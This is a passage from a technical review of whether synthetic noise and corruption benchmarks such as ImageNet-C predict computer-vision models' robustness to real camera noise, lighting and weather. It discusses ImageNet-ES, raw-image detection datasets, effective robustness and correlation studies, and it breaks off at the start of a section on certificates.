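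A good score on noise is also weak evidence that a system is robust to other conditions. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes designed to fool a network. Its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 35 per cent, almost the same as that of an ordinary ResNet-152. In fog, its accuracy was 5 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the ordinary network.

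Passing such a benchmark supports a claim such as "On ImageNet validation pictures with independent Gaussian noise of σ = 0.18, added after shrinking and before JPEG compression, our classifier is correct 60 per cent of the time." The developer should also say whether the classifier was trained on noise and, if so, which kind. The claim should mention the JPEG compression because Ford and colleagues measured lower accuracy on the published, compressed files than on pictures with the same corruptions added in memory.

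## What experiments with real cameras find

Instead of using a benchmark like ImageNet-C, researchers can change the light or the camera's settings and photograph the same scene again. This gives direct evidence about that camera and that scene. However, changing a camera's settings usually alters brightness and blur as well as noise, so it is hard to work out how much of any drop in performance comes from noise.

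Experiments with real cameras predate ImageNet-C. *On Sensor Bias in Experimental Methods for Comparing Interest-Point, Saliency, and Recognition Algorithms* (Andreopoulos and Tsotsos, 2012) varied shutter speed, gain and illumination, and found that popular vision algorithms differed considerably in their sensitivity to these changes. It concluded that image datasets tend to carry a bias from the sensor that recorded them, so a comparison of algorithms on one dataset may not hold on others. *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (Wu and Tsotsos, 2017) varied the same three factors for four object detectors and found that performance depended heavily on all three. The detectors performed better when software chose the shutter speed and gain to suit the detector than when auto exposure set them.

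### Photographs of a screen

In 2024, Baek and colleagues released ImageNet-ES, a dataset that varies environment and sensor conditions. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of 200 categories, on a large screen in a dark room, with two ceiling lamps either on or off. They photographed half of the pictures, the validation set, at 64 combinations of ISO value, shutter speed and aperture, and the other half, the test set, at 27. Five auto-exposure shots of each picture under each lighting condition brought the total to 202,000 photographs.

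In the test set, the sensor receives about 2,600 times as much light at the longest exposure and widest aperture as at the shortest exposure and narrowest aperture, and the ISO values differ by a further factor of 64. Some photographs lost the features that would identify the object.

Baek and colleagues used the validation photographs to compare ways of training ResNet-50. They fine-tuned six versions of the network on the 1,000 original validation pictures, using different kinds of augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). Every version used crops, resizing and flips. Basic augmentation also altered colours and reduced the number of tones. Advanced augmentation added AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, and DeepAugment, which passes pictures through image-processing networks with randomly disturbed weights. For three versions, they replaced half of the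 training pictures with real captures from the validation set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Augmentation | Real captures in training | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic | no | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Basic and advanced | no | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| None | yes | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Basic | yes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
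| Basic and advanced | yes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to basic augmentation raised accuracy on the synthetic benchmark ImageNet-C by 5.7 percentage points but lowered it on the real photographs by 1.3. Training on real captures without digital augmentation raised accuracy on the photographs by 6.2 points and on ImageNet-C by only 0.8. A developer who chose between these two networks by their ImageNet-C scores would have picked the one that was 6.7 points less accurate on this camera's photographs.

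The ImageNet-C scores cover all fifteen corruptions, though, so they don't show how well the noise tests alone would have ranked the networks. The network trained on real captures also had an advantage, because its training photographs came from the same camera, screen and room as the test. A drop of 1.3 points is small for a test based on 1,000 pictures, since a network tends to get photographs of the same picture all right or all wrong. The result is stronger evidence that the advanced augmentations didn't help with this camera than that they did harm.

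Another comparison in the same paper suggests the opposite. A ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4 per cent on the manually set photographs, against 50.2 for an ordinary ResNet-50. But Baek and colleagues list it as pretrained on a larger collection of pictures, so the augmentations were not the only difference. It was also fully trained, whereas the networks in the table had only been fine-tuned on 1,000 pictures. Rusak and colleagues' noise experiments showed how much the training procedure can matter. Settling the question would require training two networks on the same full-sized collection, one with the augmentations and one without.

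### Auto exposure and better settings

Camera settings had a far larger effect than any of these training methods. With the lamps on, the ordinary ResNet-50 was right about 79 per cent of the time at the best settings and less than 5 per cent of the time at the worst. With auto exposure, it was right 32.2 per cent of the time across both lighting conditions, well below its average over the 27 manual settings, even though those included extreme ones.

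Baek and colleagues attribute this to auto exposure being designed to please human viewers. The dark room may have contributed, because a camera that adjusts for dark surroundings can overexpose a bright screen. Most products use some form of auto exposure, so the auto exposure results are more relevant to a deployment claim than an average that weights every manual setting equally. But these results still depend on how the camera measured the light in this room.

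With the best manual setting, ResNet-50 reached 80.1 per cent accuracy and EfficientNet-B0, which has about 5 million parameters, reached 83.8 per cent. OpenCLIP-h, which has 632 million, reached only 79.1 per cent under auto exposure. Baek and colleagues identified the best settings from the test results, so the manual-setting figures are an upper limit for a camera that has to choose its setting in advance. No single setting suited every condition. Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points when the camera settings stayed the same.

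Which of two networks performs better can also depend on the camera settings. EfficientNet-B3 beat the much larger SwinV2-B by 1.9 points under auto exposure but lost to it by 2.2 points at the best settings. A report that ranks networks on real camera images should therefore state how the exposure was set.

Some developers add a monitor that flags unfamiliar images so that the system can ignore its own output on them. Baek and colleagues tested five such monitors with ImageNet-ES. ViM, one of the newest, was best at flagging unfamiliar kinds of object but among the worst at flagging photographs that the network had misclassified. It accepted many photographs from settings at which the network was almost always wrong. An older method that uses the network's confidence in its answer was better at flagging misclassified photographs.

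### Photographs of printed pictures

A screen emits light, while most objects only reflect it. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and photographed them with the same camera model, a Canon EOS RP. They used the same 27 manual settings and five auto-exposure shots under each of six combinations of light from two lamps, which produced the 192,000 photographs in ImageNet-ES Diverse. The table gives percentage accuracy for seven of the twelve models they tested on both datasets. The figures for the screen differ slightly from those of 2024.

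| Model | Originals | Screen, auto | Screen, manual average | Print, auto | Print, manual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix, DeepAugment and larger pretraining | 87.0 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 36.2 | 23.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2 | 51.8 | 58.3 | 21.8 | 14.0 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 62.0 | 66.3 | 33.6 | 21.4 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
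| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 |

Printing the pictures and changing the lighting cut average accuracy at manual camera settings from 65.6 to 21.4 per cent, even though the pictures, models and settings were the same. Both figures come from real captures, but neither measures how often these models would fail in use, because each depends on how the researchers staged the scene.

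On the prints, auto exposure did better than the manual settings did on average, for every model. Its poor results in 2024 were therefore at least partly due to photographing a screen. The ResNet-50 with extra augmentation and pretraining again did much better than the ordinary one, so its advantage was not limited to screens. Because the same network had both, the results still can't separate the effect of augmentation from that of pretraining.

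Baek and colleagues also tested a method they call Lens, which chooses the exposure for the network. The camera photographs a scene at several settings, and the software keeps the photograph on which the network is most confident. Auto exposure gave the twelve models an average accuracy of 59.8 per cent on the screen and 34.2 per cent on the prints. Lens raised these averages to 85.6 and 59.8 per cent when it used all 27 settings. Taking 27 photographs requires about 2.4 seconds. For EfficientNet-B0, a version that needed 0.16 seconds lost no accuracy on the screen, but on the prints it scored 31.4 per cent instead of 39.6.

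With the best setting chosen for each picture, ResNet-50 would have had an accuracy of 92.4 per cent on the screen photographs, higher than on the originals. That figure is too optimistic, because it counts a picture as correct if the network gets any of its 27 photographs right. The gains from Lens are more realistic, and they show that much of the loss was avoidable. They don't show how much of the loss was due to noise, because a better exposure can both reduce noise and restore detail in regions that were black or white.

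### Recent results for vision-language models

Newer models that link images to text also do worse on these photographs. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of CLIP that classified 87.6 per cent of the original pictures correctly. Under auto exposure, its accuracy fell to 49.0 per cent on ImageNet-ES and 37.7 per cent on ImageNet-ES Diverse. Seven methods that adapt the model or its predictions to each test picture raised accuracy only to 52.7–58.2 per cent on the first dataset and 39.1–41.7 per cent on the second.

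Im and colleagues then gave the seven methods copies of each photograph with the hue, saturation and brightness digitally altered to imitate different exposures. This lowered all seven methods' accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 0.3 to 8.1 points and changed it by less than a point on the prints. Real photographs taken at other camera settings were much more useful. CLIP scored 82.5 and 61.1 per cent when software chose the setting as in Lens. A new method that combines predictions from several photographs reached 87.9 and 67.3 per cent.

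Im and colleagues explain that brightening a photograph cannot restore light the sensor never recorded or detail lost to saturation. This is a good reason to distrust digital changes in brightness as a substitute for changes in exposure. But it is little evidence about simulated noise, because the digital changes included none. All three studies come from the same group at Seoul National University and share the same 1,000 test pictures, so their agreement doesn't show that the results would hold for other cameras.

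### What networks encode about the camera

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. They collected 356,459 Flickr photographs from many cameras, along with the recorded camera settings, and trained simple classifiers to predict those settings from the encoders' output. They masked the central 95 per cent of each image to keep the classifiers from relying on the subject of the photograph.

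The classifiers still predicted ISO value, exposure, aperture and camera maker well above chance. Guessing among the nine makers would be right 11 per cent of the time, but with every encoder trained on images and text, the classifiers were right more than 20 per cent of the time, and with some more than 30. In a test with unmasked photographs, Ramos and colleagues used CLIP to find the ten images most similar to each photograph. On average, 70 per cent of them came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other) as the photograph, compared with 53 per cent for one encoder trained only to classify images.

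The result doesn't show that the encoders recognise noise. Photographers use high ISO values mostly in dim places, so even a dark strip at the edge of an image is a clue to the ISO setting. Sharpening and compression also differ between cameras. To reduce the effect of such clues, Ramos and colleagues took 730 pairs of photographs of the same scenes under the same conditions, one with a recent smartphone and one with an older digital camera.

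Researchers report that the traces cameras and image processing leave in pictures can help or harm a model's recognition of objects, depending on whether those traces correlate with particular kinds of object. For example, if most training photographs of ambulances came from phones, a model might be less likely to recognise an ambulance in a picture from another type of camera. A synthetic-noise benchmark would probably miss this problem, because adding noise to existing photographs doesn't change which cameras took them.

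### Detecting objects in dark raw images

Several research groups have taken and labelled raw images of street scenes and other objects, so detectors can be tested on real sensor noise. *RAWDET-7* (Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these collections. Its dataset combines three of them (PASCALRAW, NOD and RAOD) with photographs from the Zurich RAW dataset, which had no labels for object detection. The table also includes LOD and AODRaw, which later studies often use.

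| Dataset | Photographs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PASCALRAW | 4,258 | day |
| NOD | 8,363 | night |
| RAOD | 20,089 | day and night |
| MultiRAW | 7,469 | day and night |
| LOD | 2,230 | low light |
| AODRaw | 7,785 | daylight, low light, rain and fog |
| RAWDET-7 | 32,552 | day and night |

Several of these sets have labelling errors. Fatima and colleagues found unlabelled objects in PASCALRAW, a label for a bicycle that wasn't there in NOD, and a motorcycle labelled as a person in RAOD. They relabelled their combined set with an object detector, kept the labels with the highest confidence scores, and had people check the results. The detector worked on finished pictures, so the new labels may leave out objects too dark for it to find. A test that ignores such objects would underestimate how many a system misses at night.

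Some low-light results come from simulated darkness instead. The dark version of PASCALRAW, for example, consists of daytime photographs darkened by computer. Liu and colleagues tested the same methods on this version and on three real sets, so their results can show whether a method that helps in simulated darkness also helps in real photographs. Two of the methods, ReconfigISP and RAW-Adapter, replace or adapt a camera's usual image processing to suit a detector. The table gives average precision in per cent with a ResNet-50 backbone, the part of the detector that extracts features from the image.

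| Processing | PASCALRAW, simulated dark | LOD | RAOD | AODRaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default image signal processor (ISP) | 83.9 | 58.8 | 41.8 | 32.4 |
| ReconfigISP | 85.6 | 53.8 | 34.4 | 29.0 |
| RAW-Adapter | 86.5 | 60.8 | 39.5 | 29.3 |

ReconfigISP and RAW-Adapter both beat the default ISP in simulated darkness, but ReconfigISP did worse than the default on all three real sets and RAW-Adapter did worse on two. With a newer backbone, both methods again beat the default in simulated darkness but did worse on every real set. On the original daytime photographs in PASCALRAW, the three kinds of processing were within 0.2 points of each other with ResNet-50, so the simulated darkness caused their differences in the first column.

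This result is a reason not to rank methods by simulated darkness alone, but it doesn't prove that the simulation is inaccurate. The real sets came from different cameras and show different objects, and two of them include daylight photographs. A more direct test would compare the simulated images with photographs taken in actual darkness by the PASCALRAW camera, showing the same kinds of object, but that comparison is missing.

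*ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. A module that adjusts the dynamic range of raw images raised average precision by 3.6 points over plain raw images on the simulated dark set and lowered it by 4.3 points on LOD. But the two tests used different backbones, and changing the detector alone can reverse the module's effect. On the low-light photographs of AODRaw, the module raised one detector's score by 2.6 points and lowered another's by 2.9.

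Simulated raw images may be more useful for training. Wang and colleagues pretrained a detector in several ways before training and testing it on the real photographs of AODRaw. Pretraining on ImageNet pictures converted to simulated raw images gave an average precision of 23.3 per cent, against 23.0 with the ordinary pictures and 21.7 with no pretraining. They suggest that the simulated images made the detector more robust to noise, but the 0.3-point gain over ordinary pictures is too small to support much of a conclusion. The conversion also changed colours and brightness, so the noise may not explain the gain.

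### How much of the damage noise causes

The experiments above show that models fail on real photographs that differ from their training pictures, and that scores on synthetic data can rank methods in the wrong order. But none of them runs the same model on the same scenes with both real noise and matching simulated noise. To find out whether a noise model predicts a system's failures, an experimenter has to separate the effect of noise from the effects of everything else that changed.

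In ImageNet-ES, exposure is the biggest complication, because a setting that lets in less light usually makes the photo darker as well as noisier. Motion blur matters less than it would on a road, because neither the camera nor the picture being photographed moved. The pictures are also flat, so the aperture has little effect on which parts are in focus, though a very small aperture softens the whole photo slightly.

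A picture photographed in place of a real object already contains noise and processing from the camera that took it, and because it is flat, it cannot cast shadows or reflect light as the object would. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their screen does not reproduce how light interacts with three-dimensional objects. They also used only one camera model, so their experiments cannot show how much the results depend on its sensor and ISP.

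The validation set of ImageNet-ES contains pairs of settings that nearly isolate noise. In one pair, both photographs have the same aperture, but the first uses ISO 200 and an exposure of 0.4 seconds, and the second uses ISO 12,800 and an exposure of 1/160 second. The second receives 1/64 of the light at 64 times the ISO, so the two should look equally bright. If a pixel has a read noise of 3 electrons and collects 10,000 electrons in the first photograph, its signal-to-noise ratio is about 100. In the second, it collects 156 electrons, and the ratio is about 12.

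Comparing a network's accuracy on such pairs would give a fair estimate of the harm done by the noise left in this camera's finished pictures after the ISP's denoising. Averages over all settings don't show this comparison. Very short exposures would still be a problem, because they can catch the screen partway through a refresh.

A new experiment could separate the effects more cleanly and also test a noise model. The experimenter would fix a camera in front of a real, motionless scene, such as a street set with parked cars and mannequins, and take 65 raw photographs in quick succession at the same settings. Averaging 64 of them would reduce random noise to an eighth without changing brightness, focus, colour or content. The remaining photograph would be the real noisy capture, and adding noise from the calibrated model to the averaged image would produce the simulated one.

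All three images must go through the same ISP with the same ISO value in their metadata, because many ISPs denoise more strongly at high ISO values. The difference in the detector's miss rate between the averaged image and the real capture measures the damage from random noise. The difference in miss rate between the real and simulated captures measures the noise model's error for this detector. Fixed defects such as hot pixels survive the averaging, so they appear in all three images. Measuring their effect would require a fourth image with the defects removed.

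Suppose the scenes contain 3,000 objects, and the detector misses 2 per cent of them in the averaged images, 5 per cent in the real captures and 4 per cent in the simulated ones. Real noise then adds 3 percentage points to the miss rate, and simulated noise adds 2. Suppose also that the detector misses 2 per cent of the objects only in the real captures and 1 per cent only in the simulated ones. The 1-point difference then has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so it is unlikely to be chance.

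Running a second detector on the same images would also show whether the simulation ranks the two detectors correctly. The experimenter would have to repeat the test with several cameras and at several light levels before applying the result to other cameras or light levels. Moving objects would need a different method, because averaging would blur them.

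## Whether synthetic scores predict real robustness across models

In the ImageNet-ES experiments, the network that scored better on ImageNet-C did worse on real photographs. This one reversal could be an exception, so researchers test dozens or hundreds of models on both synthetic corruptions and real images and measure how well the two sets of scores agree. If they agree well, a developer can choose between models using the synthetic test alone, which is what a ranking claim requires.

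The usual measure of agreement between synthetic and real scores is the Pearson correlation, r. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Some models are better than others at everything, which can make r high even if synthetic scores don't predict robustness specifically.

### How clean accuracy can produce a correlation

In this invented example, a developer tests five models on clean pictures, pictures with synthetic noise, and real photographs. The first three columns of figures give accuracy in per cent.

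| Model | Clean | Synthetic | Real | Synthetic, compared with expected | Real, compared with expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 32 | 49 | +2 | −1 |
| B | 65 | 34 | 57 | −1 | +2 |
| C | 70 | 38 | 60 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 75 | 44 | 63 | −1 | −2 |
| E | 80 | 52 | 71 | +2 | +1 |

The synthetic and real scores have a correlation of 0.95, and both tests put the five models in the same order. Clean accuracy, which the developer already knew, also puts them in that order. The best-fit lines predict a synthetic score 30 points below clean accuracy and a real score 10 points below it. The last two columns show how far each model departs from those predictions, and the correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. The noise test therefore adds nothing to what clean accuracy shows, and it would not help a developer choose between two models with the same clean accuracy.

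Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this departure effective robustness. For a model f, it is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy under the shift, and β gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model with that ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate β from standard models, meaning those trained on ImageNet alone with no special attempt at robustness. They fit the line after converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), because this gave the best fit.

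High effective robustness is not in itself a reason to choose a model. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points. Yet a customer would want the ordinary network, because the adversarial training had reduced overall accuracy so much that the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames. Effective robustness is useful for finding out whether a synthetic test gives a developer information that clean accuracy doesn't.

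### The negative result for ImageNet classifiers

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Their synthetic tests included 38 image corruptions, including those in ImageNet-C. Their real tests used what they call natural shifts, sets of unmodified images that differ from ImageNet in some way. ImageNetV2 contains images collected by repeating the procedure used for the ImageNet test set, ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, and ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The other sets come from video.

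On ImageNetV2, clean accuracy predicted the standard models' scores almost perfectly (r² rounds to 1.00). Taori and colleagues then left out the standard models and compared the others' effective robustness on synthetic and natural shifts. The table gives some of the correlations. For the "worst nearby frame" column, each model classified a video frame and its neighbours, up to ten frames away on either side, and was scored on its worst answer.

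| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | Worst nearby frame | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −0.01 | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Shot noise | −0.01 | −0.14 | 0.41 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| Impulse noise | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Speckle noise | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.43 | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| Brightness | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

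On the three sets of photographs, the noise scores were almost useless for predicting robustness. Results for individual networks fit this pattern. Training a ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment raised its average accuracy on corrupted pictures from 41.6 to 58.3 per cent, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by only 0.7 points. Another ResNet-50, trained with Gaussian noise, gained 3.4 points on corrupted pictures and 0.6 points in effective robustness. It also lost 3.2 points of clean accuracy, so its actual accuracy on ImageNetV2 must have fallen by roughly 3 points.

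The video results are more favourable to noise tests. Neighbouring frames differ in real noise, as well as in movement and compression, so a network that tolerates small random errors may well make steadier predictions across them. However, the adversarially trained networks probably account for part of this correlation, and most of them were less accurate on the video than ordinary networks.

The near-zero correlations with ImageNetV2 also need some caution. Effective robustness on that set varied little, from about −1.4 to 2.1 points for nearly all the models. With 10,000 test pictures, a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.45 points from chance alone. Some of this error cancels out because every model was tested on the same pictures, but the rest would make any true correlation look weaker.

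More importantly, none of these photographic sets isolates sensor noise, so it isn't surprising that a noise test fails to predict how well a model recognises a chair lying on its side. The study is strong evidence against using noise scores as a measure of general robustness, but it doesn't show whether simulated noise predicts performance under real noise.

### Choosing the corruptions

Taori and colleagues noted that some corruptions were better than others at predicting robustness to natural shifts. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether choosing the corruptions more carefully would improve the test.

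They trained a separate network on each of 40 corruptions to see how much training on one helped with the others. They then used a clustering program to sort the corruptions into six categories, most of which make sense to a human observer: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts, colour distortions and a mixed group. Gaussian noise, simulated high-ISO noise and multiplicative noise were all in the fine-grained artefacts category.

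To check the categories, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet models lost under each corruption. The average correlation between losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for two in different categories. A developer who tests three kinds of noise therefore learns little more than by testing one, and very little about how the model handles blur or lighting.

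Laugros and colleagues next built thousands of small benchmarks from randomly drawn corruptions and correlated the models' losses on each with their losses on five natural sets. The average correlation was 0.67 with six corruptions from two categories, 0.72 with six corruptions from six different categories, and 0.75 with three corruptions from each of the six categories. The correlation was lower when some categories had many more corruptions than others. It was 0.70 for ImageNet-C and 0.65 for ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark with sequences of slightly altered pictures.

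The direction of this result is plausible, since natural shifts usually change many features at once. Its size is less certain. With only 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.89. Comparisons between benchmarks are somewhat more precise because they all use the same models, but a difference of 0.05 is still small. The result also did not hold for ImageNetV2, where both older benchmarks predicted losses better than the new selections did. Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

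Adding more noise operators to a benchmark is a poor way to make it more predictive of general robustness. The study doesn't show which simulated noise best predicts failures on real noise, because none of its natural sets consists of noisy photographs. That would take a matched comparison of synthetic and real noise, like the earlier work on blur that Laugros and colleagues cite, in which robustness to synthetic blur was highly predictive of robustness to real blur.

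### The favourable result for street scenes

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reach the most optimistic conclusion in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They studied segmentation models all trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs taken in ordinary weather.

The synthetic test used the Cityscapes validation images with the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions applied at severity level 3. The real-world test used the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC), which has photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog. Each model's score was its intersection over union, averaged over categories such as road and pedestrian.

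| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of fifteen corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A model's score on its worst corruption predicted the real results slightly better than its mean score did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that "we do not need to go into the wild" to photograph such conditions, at least for comparing models. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, from the same group, repeats the comparison and the conclusion, so it isn't independent confirmation.

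Agnihotri and colleagues don't state how many models they compared, but they list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone trained on Cityscapes, and ran some of them at two image sizes. With 26 independent models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall correlation would be about 0.53 to 0.89, and the intervals for fog and night would both include zero. The true intervals are probably wider, because many of the models share a backbone or an architecture.

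The synthetic corruption named after a real condition was not always the best predictor of performance in that condition. Synthetic frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The pairing of brightness with night is also odd, because ImageNet-C's brightness operator makes pictures brighter and adds neither noise nor headlight glare.

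ACDC also has no separate condition for sensor noise. Its night photographs presumably contain more noise than the daytime ones, but they are also darker and include street lamps and headlights. The three noise corruptions make up a fifth of the synthetic mean, and Agnihotri and colleagues do not report how scores on those three correlate with any real condition. The mean could have a correlation of 0.759 even if the noise scores predicted nothing. The result is therefore evidence about a broad set of corruptions and bad weather, and provides little evidence about camera noise.

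### What could explain the 0.759

Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores and report no adjustment for clean accuracy. Their models range from U-Net, published in 2015, to InternImage, from 2023, so the differences in overall quality are large. A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If r_sr is the correlation between synthetic and real scores, and r_sc and r_rc are their correlations with clean scores, the correlation that remains after removing the influence of clean scores is

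(r_sr − r_sc·r_rc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_rc²))

If synthetic and real scores each had a correlation of 0.5 with clean scores, controlling for clean scores would reduce the 0.759 correlation only to 0.68. If those correlations were 0.8, it would fall to 0.33, and at 0.87 it would fall to about zero. Anyone with the models' clean Cityscapes scores could do this calculation.

The weak result for brightness hints that clean accuracy isn't the whole explanation. Brightening a daytime photograph usually reduces accuracy only slightly, so scores on this corruption should be close to clean scores. If they are, clean accuracy was a poor predictor of performance at night. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also describes brightness scores as weakly correlated with scores on ACDC as a whole.

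The type of backbone could also explain the correlation. In that benchmark, transformers withstood synthetic corruption better than convolutional networks. If they also do better in real bad weather, the difference between the two groups would by itself produce a high correlation, even if synthetic scores couldn't predict which of two transformers is more robust. The test would then be of little use to a developer who has already settled on a transformer. Calculating the correlation separately within each group would check for this, but with perhaps a dozen models in each, the estimates would be imprecise.

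### Why the studies disagree

Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, Laugros and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy, and Agnihotri and colleagues used raw scores. The choice of measure matters most where two studies used the same real photographs. On ImageNetV2, Laugros and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.85 with both older benchmarks, while Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 with their average of corruptions.

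More accurate models tend to lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2, so subtracting accuracy under a shift from clean accuracy doesn't remove the influence of clean accuracy. Laugros and colleagues say they checked that their models had comparable clean accuracies, but the models range from a plain ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a huge collection of images. In Taori and colleagues' tests, models of these two types had clean accuracies of 69.8 and 84.2 per cent. Part of the higher correlation may therefore come from clean accuracy. The two studies also used different models and corruptions, which are other possible reasons.

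Whether synthetic scores predict real robustness also depends on the kind of real shift. The combination of AugMix and DeepAugment that barely helped on ImageNetV2 gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The weather in ACDC changes the appearance of the whole image, which resembles ImageNet-C's corruptions more than a new camera angle does. Synthetic corruptions would therefore plausibly predict robustness to weather better than robustness to new angles.

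Segmentation may also differ from classification, and synthetic scores may not carry over even from one segmentation dataset to another. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* compared models' worst scores on synthetic corruptions of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with the same kind of score on ADE20K, which has more varied scenes, and found only a weak correlation. A ranking of architectures based on street scenes may therefore not hold for, say, a warehouse robot.

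In that benchmark, object detectors' average scores on ImageNet-C's corruptions also correlated strongly with their scores on a newer set of corruptions that accounts for scene depth. Using one set in place of the other can save computing time, but two synthetic tests can agree and both be poor guides to real conditions.

### What a correlation can tell a developer

Suppose that raw correlation is the right measure, because a developer only wants to know which model will do better. If the scores follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the probability that the synthetic test puts a random pair of models in the right order is

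1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If two models are picked at random, the one with the better synthetic score is truly better 77 per cent of the time for r = 0.759, 83 per cent for the snow result, and 59 per cent for brightness and night, where chance would give 50. But developers usually compare a few good models with similar scores. With the same r of 0.759, if two models' synthetic scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, the better-scoring one is truly better only about 58 per cent of the time.

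Model rankings can also depend on how strong the corruption is. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing shifts, reports that rankings changed as the shift grew stronger. They also changed across seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, and an overall average hid those changes. Suppose detector A misses 3 per cent of pedestrians in mild noise and 40 per cent in strong noise, while B misses 5 and 20 per cent. B has the better average, but A is the better choice for a camera that only produces mild noise. Agnihotri and colleagues tested only level 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. Even the mildest ImageNet-C noise can be far stronger than a camera's, so a noise ranking from such a test may apply only to noise levels the camera never produces.

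A synthetic score that predicts real robustness among existing models can stop predicting it once developers train models to improve that score. In Taori and colleagues' study, the score on brightness changes was among the better predictors of robustness on ImageNetV2. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had almost the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2 as one without that training (−0.28 points, against −0.36).

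To show convincingly that simulated noise ranks models as real noise does, a study would need to test many models, including close competitors, on both calibrated simulated noise and real noisy captures. Matched images of a motionless scene from a fixed camera would suit such a study. The researchers should report the correlation between simulated and real scores, with and without adjusting for accuracy on clean images, and state which models were trained on noise.

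Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real scores would not show how often a model fails in real use. Suppose four detectors miss 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent of pedestrians in simulated noise. On one company's roads, they miss 4, 6, 8 and 10 per cent. On another's, where the lamps are further apart, they miss 21, 22, 23 and 24 per cent. The correlation between simulated and real miss rates is exactly 1 in both places, because adding a constant to the scores or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the correlation. Both companies would correctly choose the first detector, but it would miss 4 per cent of pedestrians on one company's roads and 21 per cent on the other's, rather than the 2 per cent it missed in simulation.

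Testing several models on real images lets researchers fit a line that predicts real scores from synthetic ones. With a correlation of 0.759, the typical error for a single model would be about 65 per cent of the standard deviation of the real scores. If that standard deviation were 8 points, the prediction for a new model would typically be off by about 5 points. The line would also apply only to the mix of conditions in those real images, so the second company could not use a line fitted on the first company's roads.

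## What mathematical certificates against noise guarantee

A certificate is a guaranteed bound on how often a model will fail, valid as long as its assumptions hold. Synthetic scores don't provide such a bound, however well they correlate with real ones. Developers can get a bound for noise by counting failures in random samples or by calculating the failure probability from the network's weights. They can also use randomized smoothing, which turns a classifier into one whose answer provably stays the same when the image changes slightly.

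### Counting failures in random draws

Suppose a developer draws noise from a noise model n times, and the network gives the right answer every time. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of n successes in independent draws is (1 − p)^n. For 95 per cent confidence, the developer looks for the p at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

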